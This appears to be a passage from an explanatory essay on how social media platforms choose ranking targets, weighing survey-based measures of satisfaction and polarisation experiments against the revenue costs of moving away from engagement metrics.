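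### Measuring the outcome directly

On one reading of this record, a broader target works when its indicators measure the desired outcome directly. YouTube asked people in surveys whether they were satisfied, while watch time was only indirect evidence of satisfaction. Facebook also ran surveys, but its ranking depended on predicted behaviour and gave weight to anger for two years before the company removed the last of that weight.

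The experiments offer some support. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, tried removing reshared posts, showing fewer posts from like-minded sources and showing posts in chronological order. None of these changes affected polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues argue that such changes are too diffuse. Their own experiment targeted hostile posts and did have an effect. The comparison is imperfect because the experiments took place during different elections and mostly on different platforms.

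Other results don't fit as well. Add News reduced polarisation without targeting it, while ranking "bridging" posts higher had no significant effect on its own. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' own answers hid the other side's posts from them, so directly measuring what each person wants can still miss what people need from one another.

In all of the experiments, the researchers ranked posts by their content and measured people's attitudes separately, so polarisation itself was not a ranking target here either. This kept the final measurement independent of the ranking, but a company that adopted one of these systems would need to keep surveying people to know whether it still worked.

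YouTube's case is the weakest evidence for this reading, because the company has never shown that its surveys made viewers better off. Watch time recovered after YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, but watch time was the old target, so its recovery doesn't show that viewers benefited.

### What a company is willing to pay

A more cynical reading is that a company keeps a new indicator only while it doesn't cost too much revenue. YouTube's loss was only half a percent and lasted at most three months. Facebook switched to meaningful interactions after users had complained and were interacting less, so it had a commercial reason to change. Companies also usually choose between ranking systems by testing which one keeps users coming back, so they are unlikely to keep one that loses users.

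The strongest evidence that Facebook cared about more than the next quarter's engagement is its own estimate of how much it lost by making the changes. Zuckerberg told investors that changes to video recommendations and other parts of the service had reduced time on Facebook by about 5% in the last quarter of 2017, or 50 million hours a day. That implies people had been spending about a billion hours a day there.

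But hours aren't the same as revenue, and Facebook may have expected to gain from the change later. The Partnership on AI post points out that a better product might attract more customers. Neither case gives a figure for lost revenue or shows a company dropping an indicator because it cost too much. Such decisions would rarely become public, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that they don't happen.

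Stray also explains why a company may overestimate the cost. Suppose an online shop wants to rank products partly by their carbon footprint and tests this on last year's sales. The ranking that maximised profit on those sales will always look better, because the test holds the behaviour of customers and suppliers fixed. In reality, some customers might pay more for low-carbon goods, and suppliers might start to make them. Organic food usually costs more to produce than conventional food, but worldwide it is 22% to 35% more profitable.

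The Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggests that some changes might reduce polarisation without reducing the time people spend on a platform. If people spend more time on X with a less polarising feed, then X's existing ranking could have been improved on both measures at once. The company would still have to consider that users reported a slightly worse experience, and that the same ranking systems reduced time spent on Facebook.

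Engagement still dominated ranking in 2026. Stray and colleagues write that the major platforms' algorithms largely choose posts they predict will get views, clicks, watch time and other engagement. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) notes that YouTube has also long used surveys to align its ranking with viewers' satisfaction. But users rarely tell a platform what they think of a post, as Milli and colleagues point out, so even a company that wanted to weight satisfaction and engagement equally would have far more data on engagement.
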